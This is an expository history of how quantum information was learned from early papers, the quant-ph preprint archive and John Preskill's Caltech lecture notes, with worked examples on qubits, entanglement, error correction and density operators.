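# Textbooks, lecture notes and summer schools that shaped training in quantum information

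## What quantum information is and what a newcomer faced before 1997

Quantum information science is the study of storing, sending and processing information in quantum systems such as atoms and photons. It includes quantum computing, which would use those systems to calculate. Around 1980 Paul Benioff, Yuri Manin and Richard Feynman each wrote about computers that obey quantum mechanics, and in 1985 David Deutsch gave the idea a formal definition, but the field developed slowly until 1994. It then grew fast, drawing on physics, computer science and mathematics, long before anyone had a useful machine. As late as 2021, the Caltech physicist John Preskill wrote in *Quantum computing 40 years later* that quantum computers were "not very useful yet". The first students of the subject therefore had little hardware to experiment with and learned from papers, lecture notes, books and short courses.

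### Qubits, gates and the Bell state

A qubit is a quantum system with two basis states, written |0⟩ and |1⟩. It can be in any weighted combination of them, a|0⟩ + b|1⟩, called a superposition. The weights a and b, called amplitudes, are complex numbers with |a|² + |b|² = 1. Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability |a|² and 1 with probability |b|², and it leaves the qubit in whichever state came up, so the original a and b are lost. Rieffel and Polak, in *An Introduction to Quantum Computing for Non-Physicists*, warn readers not to picture a superposition as a value between 0 and 1 or as an ordinary bit that nobody has looked at yet. Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can be negative and can cancel one another, an effect called interference.

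Two qubits have four basis states, |00⟩, |01⟩, |10⟩ and |11⟩. If the first qubit is in the state a|0⟩ + b|1⟩ and the second is in c|0⟩ + d|1⟩, the state of the pair is their product, ac|00⟩ + ad|01⟩ + bc|10⟩ + bd|11⟩. This way of combining systems is called the tensor product. The pair can also be in states that are not products of this kind. The standard example is the Bell state, (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2. To write it as a product, ad and bc would both have to be zero while ac and bd were not, which is impossible. The Bell state is entangled, meaning that it cannot be written as a separate state for each qubit.

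A gate is an elementary operation on one or a few qubits, and a quantum circuit is a diagram of a computation as a sequence of gates and measurements, with a line for each qubit. Two gates are enough to turn |00⟩ into the Bell state. The Hadamard gate turns |0⟩ into (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and |1⟩ into (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2, so applying it to the first qubit gives (|00⟩ + |10⟩)/√2. The controlled-NOT gate then flips the second qubit whenever the first is 1, which changes |10⟩ to |11⟩ and gives the Bell state, (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2.

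Measuring both qubits of the Bell state always gives matching results, 00 half the time and 11 the other half. A pair of matching gloves posted to two cities would show the same kind of correlation, but the Bell state behaves differently when each qubit goes through a Hadamard gate before the measurement. If the pair had been 00 or 11 all along, the gates would randomize both results, and they would agree only half the time. In the Bell state, the |01⟩ and |10⟩ terms cancel, so the results still always agree. Neither qubit has its own pair of amplitudes, so physicists describe each one with a density operator, the matrix that gives the probabilities of all measurements on a system, including one that is part of a larger entangled system.

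The same circuit shows why nobody can copy an unknown qubit. Charles Bennett of IBM uses the controlled-NOT gate as a copying machine in "Quantum Information and Computation", a 1995 article for *Physics Today*, the magazine for American physicists. With a blank second qubit, the gate copies |0⟩ and |1⟩ perfectly, but given (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 it produces an entangled pair instead of two separate copies. Any other machine that copies |0⟩ and |1⟩ fails in the same way, because quantum operations act on each term of a superposition separately.

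A general state of n qubits has 2ⁿ amplitudes. For 300 qubits that is about 10⁹⁰ numbers, as Preskill points out, more than anyone could write down using every atom in the visible universe. Yet measuring the qubits yields only n ordinary bits. A useful quantum algorithm has to arrange the interference so that the wrong answers mostly cancel before measurement.

### Shor's algorithm and the problem of errors

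Until 1994, most researchers considered quantum computing a curiosity at best, according to the Montréal computer scientist Gilles Brassard (Brassard (1996), in *New Trends in Quantum Computing*). The known examples of a quantum advantage were contrived. The best was Daniel Simon's problem of finding the period of a function, but the programme committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, rejected his paper. Peter Shor, a mathematician at Bell Labs who was on the committee, recalls arguing for it (Shor (2022), in *The Early Days of Quantum Computation*). In April 1994 he adapted Simon's idea to the discrete logarithm problem, on which some codes depend, and within the same week to factoring large numbers.

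The method turns factoring into a search for a period. The computer evaluates a repeating function on a superposition of many inputs at once, then applies a Fourier transform, which picks out the frequencies in a signal. Amplitudes cancel except near multiples of the fundamental frequency, and a single measurement usually gives a value close enough to one of these multiples to reveal the period. Ordinary arithmetic then gives the factors.

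Computer scientists had two reasons to care about the algorithm. Much of the world's cryptography relied on factoring being hard, and factoring was the first natural mathematical problem on which a quantum computer appeared to be faster than a classical one. Artur Ekert and Richard Jozsa wrote a paper explaining the algorithm to physicists, and Ekert presented it at an atomic physics conference in Boulder that August. Ignacio Cirac and Peter Zoller then proposed building gates from trapped ions, which some laboratories already knew how to cool and control. Quantum computing also had a more philosophical attraction. The Oxford physicist Andrew Steane (Steane (1997), in *Quantum computing*) argued that either nature permits a machine precise enough to factor very large numbers, or there are fundamental limits to precision, and that physicists would learn something important in either case.

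In May 1994 Rolf Landauer raised a serious objection to quantum computers, which seemed to have no protection against errors. Qubits interact with their surroundings and lose their superpositions, a process called decoherence. Without protection, each step of an N-step computation would need to be accurate to about one part in N. Useful factoring might take a billion steps, and experimenters thought the accuracy this required was absurd. Ordinary computers guard against errors by comparing copies of the data, but quantum mechanics forbids the copying, and the comparison looks like a measurement that would destroy the state.

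In 1995 Shor found a way to correct errors without copying the qubit. A three-qubit code turns a|0⟩ + b|1⟩ into a|000⟩ + b|111⟩, an entangled state that contains no copies of the original. If one qubit flips, testing which one disagrees with the others locates the error without revealing whether the value was 0 or 1. A qubit can also suffer a phase error, in which b becomes −b, and the three-qubit code makes those three times as likely. But the Hadamard gate turns one kind of error into the other, so Shor nested one code inside another to make a nine-qubit code that corrects both. His paper came out in October 1995, the same month Bennett told physicists that error would probably never be "definitively solved" for quantum machines as it had been for classical ones. Better codes from Steane, and from Robert Calderbank and Shor, followed within months. By the end of 1996 theorists knew that,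 in principle, arbitrarily long computations were possible if errors were rare enough and not too strongly correlated.

This may have kept people in the field. Shor remembers that it set off a burst of research into building quantum computers, and Steane wrote in 1997 that error correction had resolved an impasse. But both men had invented codes, so they are not neutral witnesses, and neither counted who stayed. Still, the most damaging argument against quantum computing had lost much of its force in about two and a half years. Steane nevertheless did not expect a machine that could factor large numbers in his lifetime.

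### What physicists and computer scientists each lacked

Quantum error correction combined quantum mechanics with the classical theory of error-correcting codes, and few people had studied both. Shor thinks he followed an early talk on quantum computing better than other computer scientists because he had taken physics courses in college. He had never studied error-correcting codes in school, but learned about them while working among the mathematicians at Bell Labs.

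Steane's review, written for physicists, spends two early sections on classical subjects: how to measure information, compress it and send it through a noisy channel, what a Turing machine is, and how computer scientists sort problems by the number of steps they require. He calls this textbook material but includes it because "the ideas may be new" to his readers.

Computer scientists needed to learn quantum mechanics, and Bennett opens his article by reporting that they have been asking physicists for help with it. A few years later, in *From Cbits to Qbits*, the Cornell physicist David Mermin described teaching the necessary quantum mechanics in the first four or five lectures of a course. When he mentioned this over lunch to the director of a physics institute, the director replied that nothing taught after so short an introduction could have serious intellectual content. Mermin conceded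 that physicists need years to get a feeling for the theory, but they spend most of those years on continuous systems and on matching the formalism to real experiments, whereas an abstract quantum computer is a finite collection of two-state systems. He quotes a computer scientist who exclaimed "they're just vectors!" on finally understanding the physicists' mysterious notation for states.

This suggests that the computer scientists had less to learn than they feared, provided someone picked out the right part of the theory for them. The usual quantum mechanics course didn't do this. It typically began with the wave function of a single particle moving in space, and about two-thirds of the 76 American instructors surveyed in *Characterization of Upper-Level Undergraduate Quantum Mechanics Courses in the U.S.* (Kruse, Griston and Wilcox, 2025) still begin that way. The tensor product matters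 only when systems are combined, and courses taught little about that. Daniel Schroeder, a physicist at Weber State University, could find no quantum mechanics textbook that used the word "entanglement" before 1998, and no undergraduate one until 2003 (*Entanglement isn't just for spin*, 2017). He has met physicists with doctorates who believed that every particle has its own wave function, although particles in a Bell state do not.

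Even where the word was missing, students did meet entangled states when they studied pairs of spins or atoms with several electrons. In atoms, Schroeder says, other complications tended to obscure the idea. He offers good evidence that courses seldom treated combined systems as a separate topic, but weaker evidence that students never saw a tensor product. Mathematics courses did not reliably teach tensor products. An instructor quoted in *The interdisciplinary quantum information classroom* (2022) observes that linear algebra classes usually leave them out, and Rieffel and Polak included an appendix on them for computer scientists.

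### The reading list in early 1996

In February 1996 Brassard surveyed the field for a computer science symposium in Grenoble, and under the heading "Good Starting Points" he listed eight readings for beginners, none of them a textbook. Five were articles published in October 1995: Seth Lloyd in *Scientific American*, Tim Folger in *Discover*, Bennett in *Physics Today*, David DiVincenzo in *Science*, and Bennett and DiVincenzo together in *Nature*. The others were an earlier essay of Brassard's own, a chapter by André Berthiaume in a volume still in press, and Shor's account of the factoring algorithm, still a manuscript. Brassard also gave the addresses of three tutorials on the World Wide Web.

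Many of the research papers beyond these introductions had not yet appeared in print. Of the 38 works in Brassard's bibliography, 16 were manuscripts, submissions or papers in press. His decision to include only work from 1995 onwards inflates the share, but that was also the work a newcomer most needed to catch up. Most of it was available from the physics preprint archive at Los Alamos, to which he directed his readers.

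Bennett's article was probably the most substantial item on the list that a physicist would come across by chance. Its seven pages cover the definition of a qubit, gates, data compression, teleportation, Shor's algorithm and the prospects for experiments. The article condenses this material well, but it is hard to follow on topics outside the reader's own field. Density matrices and their entropy appear as formulas with almost no explanation, and NP-completeness, a central idea of complexity theory, is covered only in a parenthesis. There are no exercises for readers to check their understanding.

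A newcomer was looking for a canon and an entry path. A canon is the set of results, examples, notation and texts that people in a field expect one another to know. An entry path is the sequence of reading, exercises and contacts that takes an outsider to research. A field can standardize its language, its content or its route into research, and progress on one does not necessarily bring progress on the others. For example, two students may use the same notation for every gate but have learned different theorems, or know the same theorems but have trained in very different ways.

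Terminology was partly settled by 1996. "Qubit" had caught on, though Mermin thought the spelling preposterous and campaigned for "Qbit". But Bennett used "XOR" and Brassard used "quantum exclusive-or" for the gate Mermin called the controlled-NOT, and physicists wrote σₓ for the operation that quantum computer scientists preferred to call X.

Brassard and Bennett both put Shor's algorithm, quantum cryptography, teleportation and the purification of damaged entanglement near the centre of the subject, which is more agreement than the state of the literature would suggest. This is weaker evidence of a general canon than it looks, because the two men were long-standing collaborators who thanked each other in print, and Bennett, DiVincenzo or both had written three of the eight starting points.

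Newcomers had almost no common route into the field, and much depended on whom they knew. While working on a five-qubit code, Shor asked the mathematician Neil Sloane how to compute its symmetries. Sloane lent him a program written for a problem of his own, and the two problems turned out to share the same group of 5,160,960 symmetries. This coincidence led them to a general theory of quantum codes. Alexei Kitaev, in Russia, had heard of the factoring result but could not get the paper, so he worked out a different proof himself, which few beginners could have done.

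## How the quant-ph preprint archive gave the field one place to read

Kitaev's trouble getting Shor's paper was an example of an old problem in physics. Journals were slow, so researchers kept up by reading preprints, which are papers that authors make public before journal review. For years they mailed printed copies to one another. A large group in high-energy physics typically spent $15,000 to $20,000 a year on this, according to Paul Ginsparg's *first steps toward electronic research communication* (1994). Anyone not on the right mailing lists had to wait for the journal or find a colleague with a copy.

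Ginsparg, a physicist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, spent a few afternoons in the summer of 1991 writing software to distribute preprints by e-mail. His archive, later named arXiv, opened that August with 160 e-mail addresses on its list and covered one branch of theoretical physics. By 1994 it and related archives had more than 20,000 users in over 60 countries. Quantum physics got its own section, quant-ph, in December 1994, and within a few months the main authors in quantum computing were posting there.

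### From the author's e-mail to the reader's printer

In 1995 authors submitted papers by e-mail or file transfer, and from June 1996 they could also upload them through a web page. A paper was usually a text file in TeX, a typesetting system that turns typed commands into printed equations, with the title, authors and abstract at the top in a fixed format. The software numbered each paper by section, year, month and order within the month, so quant-ph/9503016 was the sixteenth quant-ph paper of March 1995. No referee read the papers, but from January 1996 the server rejected files that it could not turn into a printable document.

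Every weekday, subscribers received an e-mail with the titles and abstracts of the new papers. Readers could get a paper for free by e-mailing back its number or downloading the file over the internet, and then print it. An author could cross-list a paper that also concerned another field, so that it appeared in that field's listing under its original number.

An author who found a mistake could replace the paper with a revised version, and the software checked that the same person had submitted both. Nobody could remove a paper. An author could only post a note withdrawing it, which Ginsparg expected to be more embarrassing than an error in a printed preprint that people soon forgot. Authors still use revisions to correct serious errors. A comment in *Authors and titles for January 2026* (2026), one of the archive's monthly listings, reports that Archishna Bhattacharyya, Arthur Mehta and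 Yuming Zhao found an error in the first version of their paper on quantum channel capacities and significantly changed the faulty construction.

Everyone on the network got the same listing on the same day. Ginsparg called this a form of democracy, because a beginning graduate student saw new results as early as a senior professor did. He also predicted that archives would be especially useful to new interdisciplinary fields that had no journals of their own, a description that fits quantum information in 1995. But he was promoting his own invention, and much of his evidence about equal access came from messages that grateful physicists had sent him. Access also depended on equipment. Web requests to the server followed a weekly cycle in early 1994, and Ginsparg took this as evidence that many physicists could not easily get online at weekends.

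### The delay in print and the word "qubit"

Ginsparg put the usual wait for a journal article at six months to a year. The early papers on quantum computing roughly fit this estimate. *Physical Review A* received *Good quantum error-correcting codes exist* (Calderbank and Shor, 1996) on 12 September 1995 and printed it in August 1996. David DiVincenzo's proof that two-qubit gates are enough for quantum computation reached the archive in July 1994 and appeared in the same journal in 1995.

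The paper that introduced the word "qubit" took longer to publish. Benjamin Schumacher, a physicist at Kenyon College in Ohio, submitted "Quantum Coding" to *Physical Review A* in 1993, and it came out in April 1995, according to Preskill's 2015 blog post *Who named the qubit?*. By then, a follow-up paper that Schumacher wrote with Richard Jozsa had already appeared in another journal, so people following the journals saw the later work first. The delay was unusually long, but it shows how badly the order of publication could mislead a newcomer. Neither paper was ever on arXiv, so the archive did not make either one available sooner.

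The word "qubit" began as a joke in 1992, when Schumacher and William Wootters were discussing whether quantum mechanics needed its own measure of information and laughed at the idea of measuring things in qubits. Schumacher then decided it was a good idea and used the term at a conference in Dallas that year. Tom Siegfried, who reported on the meeting for a local newspaper, tells the story in Science News' *A quarter century ago, the qubit was born*. He calls Schumacher's talk the first scientific presentation to define the word.

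Schumacher gave the new unit a precise meaning. Suppose a source sends a long series of qubits, each in a state picked at random from a fixed list, and the density operator ρ describes the average signal. He proved that n of these signals fit into about nS(ρ) qubits with almost no loss, but not into fewer, where S(ρ) = −Tr(ρ log₂ ρ) is the von Neumann entropy. For example, if each signal is |0⟩ or (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 with equal probability, S(ρ) is about 0.60, so a thousand signals fit into roughly 600 qubits. This compression is possible because the two states overlap, so a receiver could not reliably tell them apart. Schumacher's theorem is the quantum counterpart of Claude Shannon's theorem on how far a classical message can be compressed.

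In *A Brief Prehistory of Qubits*, Schumacher recalls that he originally wanted to know whether signals could carry as much classical information as a limit called the Holevo bound allows. This proved very difficult. He introduced compression and the qubit as another way to interpret the entropy, and the mathematics later helped to solve the original problem.

Before 1995 physicists generally said "two-level quantum system". Preskill thinks "qubit" caught on partly because it was shorter and partly because it presented a quantum state as a kind of information. Carlton Caves and Christopher Fuchs complained in a footnote that "qubit" had no standard English pronunciation. Fuchs told a correspondent in a 1999 letter, included in his *Notes on a Paulian Idea*, that they preferred "q-bit" but accepted "qubit" because others already used it. Mermin explains in *Copenhagen Computation* that he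 wrote "Qbit" because he constantly needed to set it beside "Cbit", his word for a classical bit, and "qubit" paired awkwardly with it. By 2015 Preskill was cheerfully telling him to give up his spelling.

### When quant-ph began, and who used it

The archive's listings date the opening of quant-ph to 21 December 1994, although there are also listings for earlier months. *Authors and titles for December 1994* (1994) has 21 entries, of which 12 have quant-ph numbers and nine are cross-listings. The 12 entries in *Authors and titles for November 1994* (1994) and the two in *Authors and titles for July 1994* (1994) all have numbers from other sections, so someone must have cross-listed them after quant-ph opened.

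Ginsparg set up quant-ph to relieve hep-th, the original archive, which had filled up with papers that belonged nowhere else. He did not create it for quantum computing. The first 12 quant-ph papers dealt with subjects such as squeezed light, decoherence and the foundations of quantum mechanics, and none had quantum computation in its title. That month Karl Svozil posted two papers on quantum computation and one on quantum recursion theory to hep-th. DiVincenzo's paper on two-qubit gates was in the condensed matter section. A reader in 1994 would have had to check several sections to find the few papers on quantum computing.

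This changed in March 1995 with *Elementary gates for quantum computation* (Barenco, Bennett and colleagues, 1995). Its nine authors, from eight institutions in four countries, sent the paper to *Physical Review A* on 22 March and posted it to quant-ph the next day. They proved that controlled-NOT and single-qubit gates together can build any operation on any number of qubits.

One step in the proof shows that two controlled-NOTs and at most four single-qubit gates are enough to apply any operation W to the second qubit only when the first is 1. Up to a phase, which one more gate supplies, any such W equals AXBXC, where X flips a qubit and A, B and C are single-qubit operations chosen so that ABC does nothing. The proof replaces each X with a controlled-NOT, so the flips happen and the second qubit undergoes W only if the first qubit is 1. Otherwise A, B and C cancel.

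This was also the first paper posted to arXiv to contain the word "qubit", according to *20 years of qubits*, an e-mail from Ginsparg that Preskill published in 2015. It credited Schumacher and Jozsa for the term. The next paper in the sequence, *Conditional Quantum Dynamics and Logic Gates* by Barenco, Deutsch and colleagues, explained in brackets that qubits are two-state quantum systems but credited nobody. Preskill first used the word in a paper he posted eleven months later.

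Ginsparg searched arXiv for "qubit" and counted, month by month, the occurrences of the word and the documents containing it. By 2015 there were 669,394 occurrences in 29,587 documents, or about 23 per document. He then sorted the documents by primary section, the main subject category each is filed under.

| Primary section | Documents containing "qubit" | Share |
|---|---|---|
| quant-ph | 22,096 | 75% |
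| Condensed matter: mesoscopic systems | 3,350 | 11% |
| Condensed matter: superconductivity | 880 | 3% |
| All computer science sections | about 400 | 1.4% |
| of which computational complexity | 85 | 0.3% |

A three-quarters share for one section is good evidence that the field had a common place to read. The second and third rows probably reflect hardware, since many experimenters make qubits from superconducting circuits or tiny semiconductor devices.

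The computer science figures are striking because complexity theorists helped found the subject. They could mean that few computer scientists wrote about qubits, or that those who did posted to quant-ph. The second explanation seems more likely, because the 14 archives that Ginsparg listed in 1994 included none for complexity theory. Authors had to post elsewhere at first, and the habit may have lasted. Richard Cleve was in the computer science department at Calgary when he worked on the 1995 gates paper, and *Authors and titles for February 2026* (2026) includes a new paper by Cleve and Alex May, filed under quant-ph alone. A few examples can't settle the question, though, and Ginsparg sorted the papers only by section, not by the authors' departments. His count also leaves out computer scientists who published in conference proceedings and never posted to arXiv.

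Counting a word has other problems. Ginsparg's graph starts in December 1994, three months too early, because Svozil rewrote one of his hep-th papers in 2004 and used "qubit" in the new version. The count leaves out Schumacher's first two papers and any others that used only "Qbit" or "two-state system". It also doesn't correct for the growth of arXiv itself, which must account for some of the increase. Ginsparg thought the data good enough to study the spread of the word like an epidemic, as the historian David Kaiser had done for Feynman diagrams. Such a study would show who wrote the word and when, but not who read the papers or whether a student who used the word could apply the concept.

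### Access without selection or order

Quant-ph gave newcomers access to nearly everything but very little help in choosing what to read. In the month it opened, a reader could get through the whole listing in an afternoon. The section had 1,278 entries in January 2026 and 1,273 in February, including cross-listings, and *Authors and titles for November 2025* (2025) has 1,301. At least 950 of the January papers had quant-ph as their primary section. Spending five minutes on each January entry would take more than 100 hours.

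The archive lists these papers roughly in the order they arrive. The first 15 for November 2025 include a doctoral thesis, a survey of "quantum machine unlearning", a scheme for routing vehicles and a page-and-a-half rebuttal of a paper posted the month before. Volunteer moderators screen submissions but do not referee them or tell readers which ones matter.

The early papers on universal gates were all worth reading, but a student needed to know how they fitted together. Deutsch showed in 1989 that a certain three-qubit gate was universal, DiVincenzo reduced the number of qubits to two, and Barenco, Bennett and colleagues then showed that controlled-NOT and single-qubit gates were enough. A student short of time could start with the last of these papers, but the archive's numbering did not indicate this, and the papers were not even in the same section. Adán Cabello sorted papers by hand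 in his *Bibliographic guide to the foundations of quantum mechanics and quantum information*, first posted in December 2000. It groups papers by topic and gives the main result of many of them in a line. This greatly helps readers who already know what a universal gate is, but it does not teach the subject.

### Attempts to add selection

Ginsparg had seen the need for selection by 1994, when he suggested that referees could either filter papers before the archive distributed them or review them afterwards. The second option would let everyone read a paper while the experts were still judging it. An article in Europhysics News (1996) described a similar scheme, in which outside groups would review papers already in the unfiltered archive. Reviewers could add a paper to their selection years later if its importance became clear. The article's example of a good paper that was first rejected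 was George Zweig's work on quarks. Simon's paper on period finding, which the STOC committee turned down, is an equally good example.

By June 1998, Daniel Gottesman, a quantum computing theorist then at Los Alamos, was running a website with reviews of quantum computation preprints that were already in circulation. In *changing standards for academic publication*, a short message to a mailing list, Michael Nielsen (1998) called the site an experiment and imagined similar systems replacing peer review at journals, which has not happened. He gave no figures on how many papers the site covered or how many people read it.

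One likely difficulty is that reviewing is hard work and brings volunteers little reward. PhysicsOverflow, a question-and-answer site for physicists, also invites open reviews of papers. Its page *Recent activity in Reviews I* shows 209 submissions, of which 166 have no review. This is only suggestive, because the site covers all of physics and may have too few users.

SciRate, which the quantum computing theorist Dave Bacon started in 2007, takes much less effort to use. It displays new arXiv papers and lets registered readers vote for the ones they like. Voting takes a second, and the totals help busy researchers pick a few papers from a day's listing. One such listing, *Showing new listings for Friday, 6 June 2025* (2025), had 40 new submissions. But the votes measure attention. Readers can vote for a paper because of its title or authors without checking the proofs, and good work on an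 unfashionable topic may get no votes.

The journal *Quantum*, which researchers founded in 2016, went back to conventional refereeing, but its authors still post their papers to arXiv, where anyone can read them. Announcing the journal's 2,026th paper, Quantum (2026) argued that the growing number of publications made selection by the community more important than ever. The journal is selective. It took nearly ten years to publish those papers, while quant-ph had more entries than that in January and February 2026 alone.

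The journal *Quantum*'s *Guidelines for referees* call for a very significant technical or conceptual contribution that is highly relevant to experts, and they rule out work that is correct but incremental. These standards are sensible for a research journal, but a beginner mostly needs results that experts already know, presented in a sensible order with exercises to test understanding.

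## How Preskill's Caltech lecture notes taught the subject

John Preskill's lecture notes gave beginners an ordered course with exercises, which the archive could not. They come from Physics 229, a two-term course that Preskill first taught at Caltech in 1997–98. He taught it again the next year with Alexei Kitaev, the Russian physicist who had worked out his own proof of Shor's factoring result. A fuller version in 2000–01 lasted three terms. *Course Information for Physics 219/Computer Science 219 Quantum Computation*, the web page where Preskill still posts the notes, gives these dates. Caltech has since renumbered the course and was still offering it in spring 2026.

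### A particle theorist learns the subject

Preskill began his career in particle physics and cosmology. Like many theorists of his generation, he was waiting for the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant accelerator under construction in Texas, when Congress cancelled it in 1993. He told David Zierler in *John Preskill* (2021), an oral history for the American Institute of Physics, that the loss left him "in a mood to think about different things". He already knew some quantum information theory because he had been studying what happens to information that falls into a black hole.

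Quantum computing did not impress Preskill at first. Charles Bennett spent a sabbatical year at Caltech in the early 1990s and told him about David Deutsch's 1985 paper, which Preskill mistook for a fancy description of computers that flip coins, as he recalls in New Quantum Era's podcast interview *Black hole physics and new states of quantum matter with John Preskill*. He changed his mind in 1994, when Artur Ekert came to Caltech to talk about quantum cryptography and mentioned Shor's algorithm. Preskill admits he may have embellished the memory of his amazement, but the main point is supported by the much earlier *Introduction and Overview*, the first chapter of the notes, where he wrote that he probably would not be teaching the course if it were not for Shor.

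Preskill told New Quantum Era that he taught quantum information because teaching is the best way to learn something. He had done the same with black holes a few years before. So he was fairly new to the subject when he wrote the notes, and had recently needed many of the explanations in them himself.

Preskill had a defence research grant large enough to pay a long-term visitor, and he asked colleagues whom to invite. He heard that Richard Jozsa had met a remarkable young Russian, Kitaev, at a conference in Japan. When Preskill and Kitaev first met, over coffee in 1997, Kitaev described a way to protect a quantum computer from noise by using anyons, particles that can exist only in two dimensions. Moving some kinds of anyon around one another changes their joint state, and a disturbance in any one place hardly affects the information stored in that state. According to Zierler's transcript,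 Preskill understood the idea within 15 minutes because he had already studied both anyons and error correction, though he had not connected them. The grant then paid for the year in which they taught the course together. Kitaev's lectures became part of the basis for a separate textbook, *Classical and Quantum Computation*, which he wrote with Alexander Shen and Mikhail Vyalyi.

Preskill hoped to attract physicists, mathematicians, computer scientists and engineers. He told them an earlier course in quantum mechanics would be useful but might not be essential, and he promised to review information theory, coding theory and complexity theory as they came up. In the first lecture he warned them that they would get a theoretical physicist's view, and asked them to tell him when he assumed too much.

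### What the chapters covered, and in what order

Preskill wrote the first six chapters in 1997–98. They filled 321 pages in a single free file, and Chapters 2, 3, 5 and 6 ended with exercises.

Chapter 1 surveys the subject in 30 pages, from the energy needed to erase a bit to the hardware that experimenters were trying to build. One example is a problem due to Deutsch. A box takes 24 hours to compute a function f with a one-bit input and a one-bit output, and someone needs to know by tomorrow whether f(0) and f(1) are equal. An ordinary computer has to run the box twice, which takes 48 hours, but a quantum computer needs only one run. It prepares a first qubit in (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 as the input and a second in (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2. The box flips the second qubit whenever f is 1, which only reverses the sign of (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2. Apart from an overall sign that has no effect, the first qubit ends up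 in (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 if f(0) and f(1) are equal and in (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2 if they differ. A Hadamard gate turns these two states into |0⟩ and |1⟩, which a measurement can tell apart.

Students met this material before the rules of quantum mechanics, which Preskill left until chapter 2. Newcomers therefore had to take some steps on trust, but they knew from the start what the rules were for. Chapters 2 and 3 cover states, measurements and noise in 102 pages, nearly a third of the file. They introduce the density operator, which students need for the information theory in chapter 5, and a description of noise, which they need for error correction.

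Chapter 4, on entanglement, begins with Bell inequalities, which limit how strongly measurements on separated particles can be correlated if each particle carries predetermined results. Entangled particles can exceed these limits. The chapter then covers applications, including quantum cryptography and teleportation.

Chapter 5 covers information theory and opens with a section called "Shannon for Dummies", for readers who have never studied it. In *Quantum Shannon Theory*, a revised version of the chapter, Preskill (2016) says he can fit the classical theory into about 13 pages by leaving out distracting details. The main idea is to count only the messages likely to occur. If each of n bits is 1 with probability p, nearly every message contains about np ones, and there are roughly 2ⁿᴴ such messages, where H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). Numbering just those messages takes about nH bits.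 For p = 0.11, H is almost exactly a half, so a thousand bits fit into about 500.

Preskill's notes teach Shannon's theorem on compressing classical messages first, which prepares students for Schumacher's theorem on compressing qubits. Every density operator is diagonal in some basis, and its diagonal entries there are probabilities. In that basis a quantum source looks like a classical one, and Shannon's counting argument gives the von Neumann entropy. Physicists who had never seen Shannon's theorem could learn both theorems in one chapter.

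Chapter 6, on computation, is the longest of the six at 91 pages. Preskill begins with ordinary logic circuits and the theory of how many gates a problem requires, which physicists lacked, before turning to quantum circuits. He covers Shor's algorithm and Lov Grover's method of searching N items in about √N steps, but also gives much space to the limits of quantum computers. In one section he proves that no quantum algorithm can search faster than Grover's, and in another he discusses problems on which quantum computers have no advantage. He also shows that an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum one without much memory, although it may take an enormously long time. The ordinary computer adds up the contributions to an amplitude one at a time, reusing the same memory for each.

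In 1999 Preskill added chapter 7, which has 92 pages on error correction. In 2004 he added chapter 9 on computing with anyons, the idea Kitaev had explained over coffee.

The order of topics changed over the years. The schedule in Preskill (2005), *Ph219/CS219 Quantum Computation*, put information theory before circuits in the autumn of 2005. Three years later, students learned circuits and algorithms first and did not reach Shannon's theory until May. Preskill eventually moved the information theory chapter to the end of the notes, and he now says it should make sense without the other chapters. A student who mainly wanted to understand Shor's algorithm could therefore skip 64 of the original 321 pages.

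### From the whole system to one of its parts

Chapter 2, *Foundations I*, starts with the rules for an isolated system. Its state is a vector of length one. A measurement projects the vector onto one of a set of perpendicular directions, with probabilities given by the squared amplitudes. Between measurements the state changes by a unitary transformation, which preserves lengths and can be reversed.

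Preskill then points out that these rules appear to fail almost everywhere. They describe a complete system, and ultimately the whole universe, but an experimenter observes only a small part of it. For that experimenter, the state is generally no longer a vector, measurements need not correspond to perpendicular directions, and changes need not be reversible. Preskill derives what the experimenter sees from the original rules rather than introducing new ones, and much of chapters 2 and 3 consists of such derivations.

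Preskill begins with two qubits in the state a|00⟩ + b|11⟩. Qubit A is in the room and qubit B is locked in a vault. If someone measures only A, the average result is a sum of four terms. Two come from |00⟩ and |11⟩ separately. The other two combine |00⟩ with |11⟩ and would produce interference, but each is multiplied by the overlap between B's states |0⟩ and |1⟩, which is zero because those states are perpendicular. The average is therefore |a|² times the average for a qubit in |0⟩, plus |b|² times the average for a qubit in |1⟩.

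All the predictions for A therefore fit into a two-by-two matrix with |a|² and |b|² on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This is the density operator of A, written ρ. The average result of any measurement M is Tr(Mρ), the sum of the diagonal entries of the matrix product Mρ.

In the Bell state, |a|² and |b|² are both 1/2. It is tempting to think that half of a Bell state is the same as a single qubit in the superposition (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2, since measuring either one gives 0 half the time and 1 the other half. Their density operators are different:

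| Qubit | Density operator, row by row | Chance of 0 | Chance of \|+⟩ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of a Bell state | (1/2, 0), (0, 1/2) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| (\|0⟩ + \|1⟩)/√2 | (1/2, 1/2), (1/2, 1/2) | 1/2 | 1 |

The last column is for a measurement that distinguishes |+⟩ = (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 from |−⟩ = (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2. An experimenter can carry it out by applying a Hadamard gate and then reading 0 or 1. The chance of |+⟩ is half the sum of the matrix's four entries. For half of a Bell state that is ½(½ + 0 + 0 + ½) = ½, so each result comes up half the time. For the superposition it is ½(½ + ½ + ½ + ½) = 1, so the result is always |+⟩. The off-diagonal entries represent the interference, and they are zero for half of a Bell state. In the 1998 notes, Preskill works this example with electron spins, where |0⟩ is spin up along the vertical axis and |+⟩ is spin up along a horizontal one.

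The density operator for one qubit of a Bell state also describes a qubit prepared by tossing a coin to choose between |0⟩ and |1⟩, or between |+⟩ and |−⟩. No measurement on the qubit can distinguish these two procedures, so nobody can use a Bell state to send a message faster than light. A distant partner's choice of how to measure qubit B determines which description fits qubit A, but the person holding A sees random results either way.

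Decoherence follows from the same calculation, so a student who has followed the argument about the vault needs no new law of physics to understand it. Suppose a qubit A in a computer starts in a|0⟩ + b|1⟩, and an interaction with a stray particle B flips B only when A is 1. The pair ends up in a|00⟩ + b|11⟩. The off-diagonal entries of A's density operator disappear, and so does the interference that Shor's algorithm depends on.

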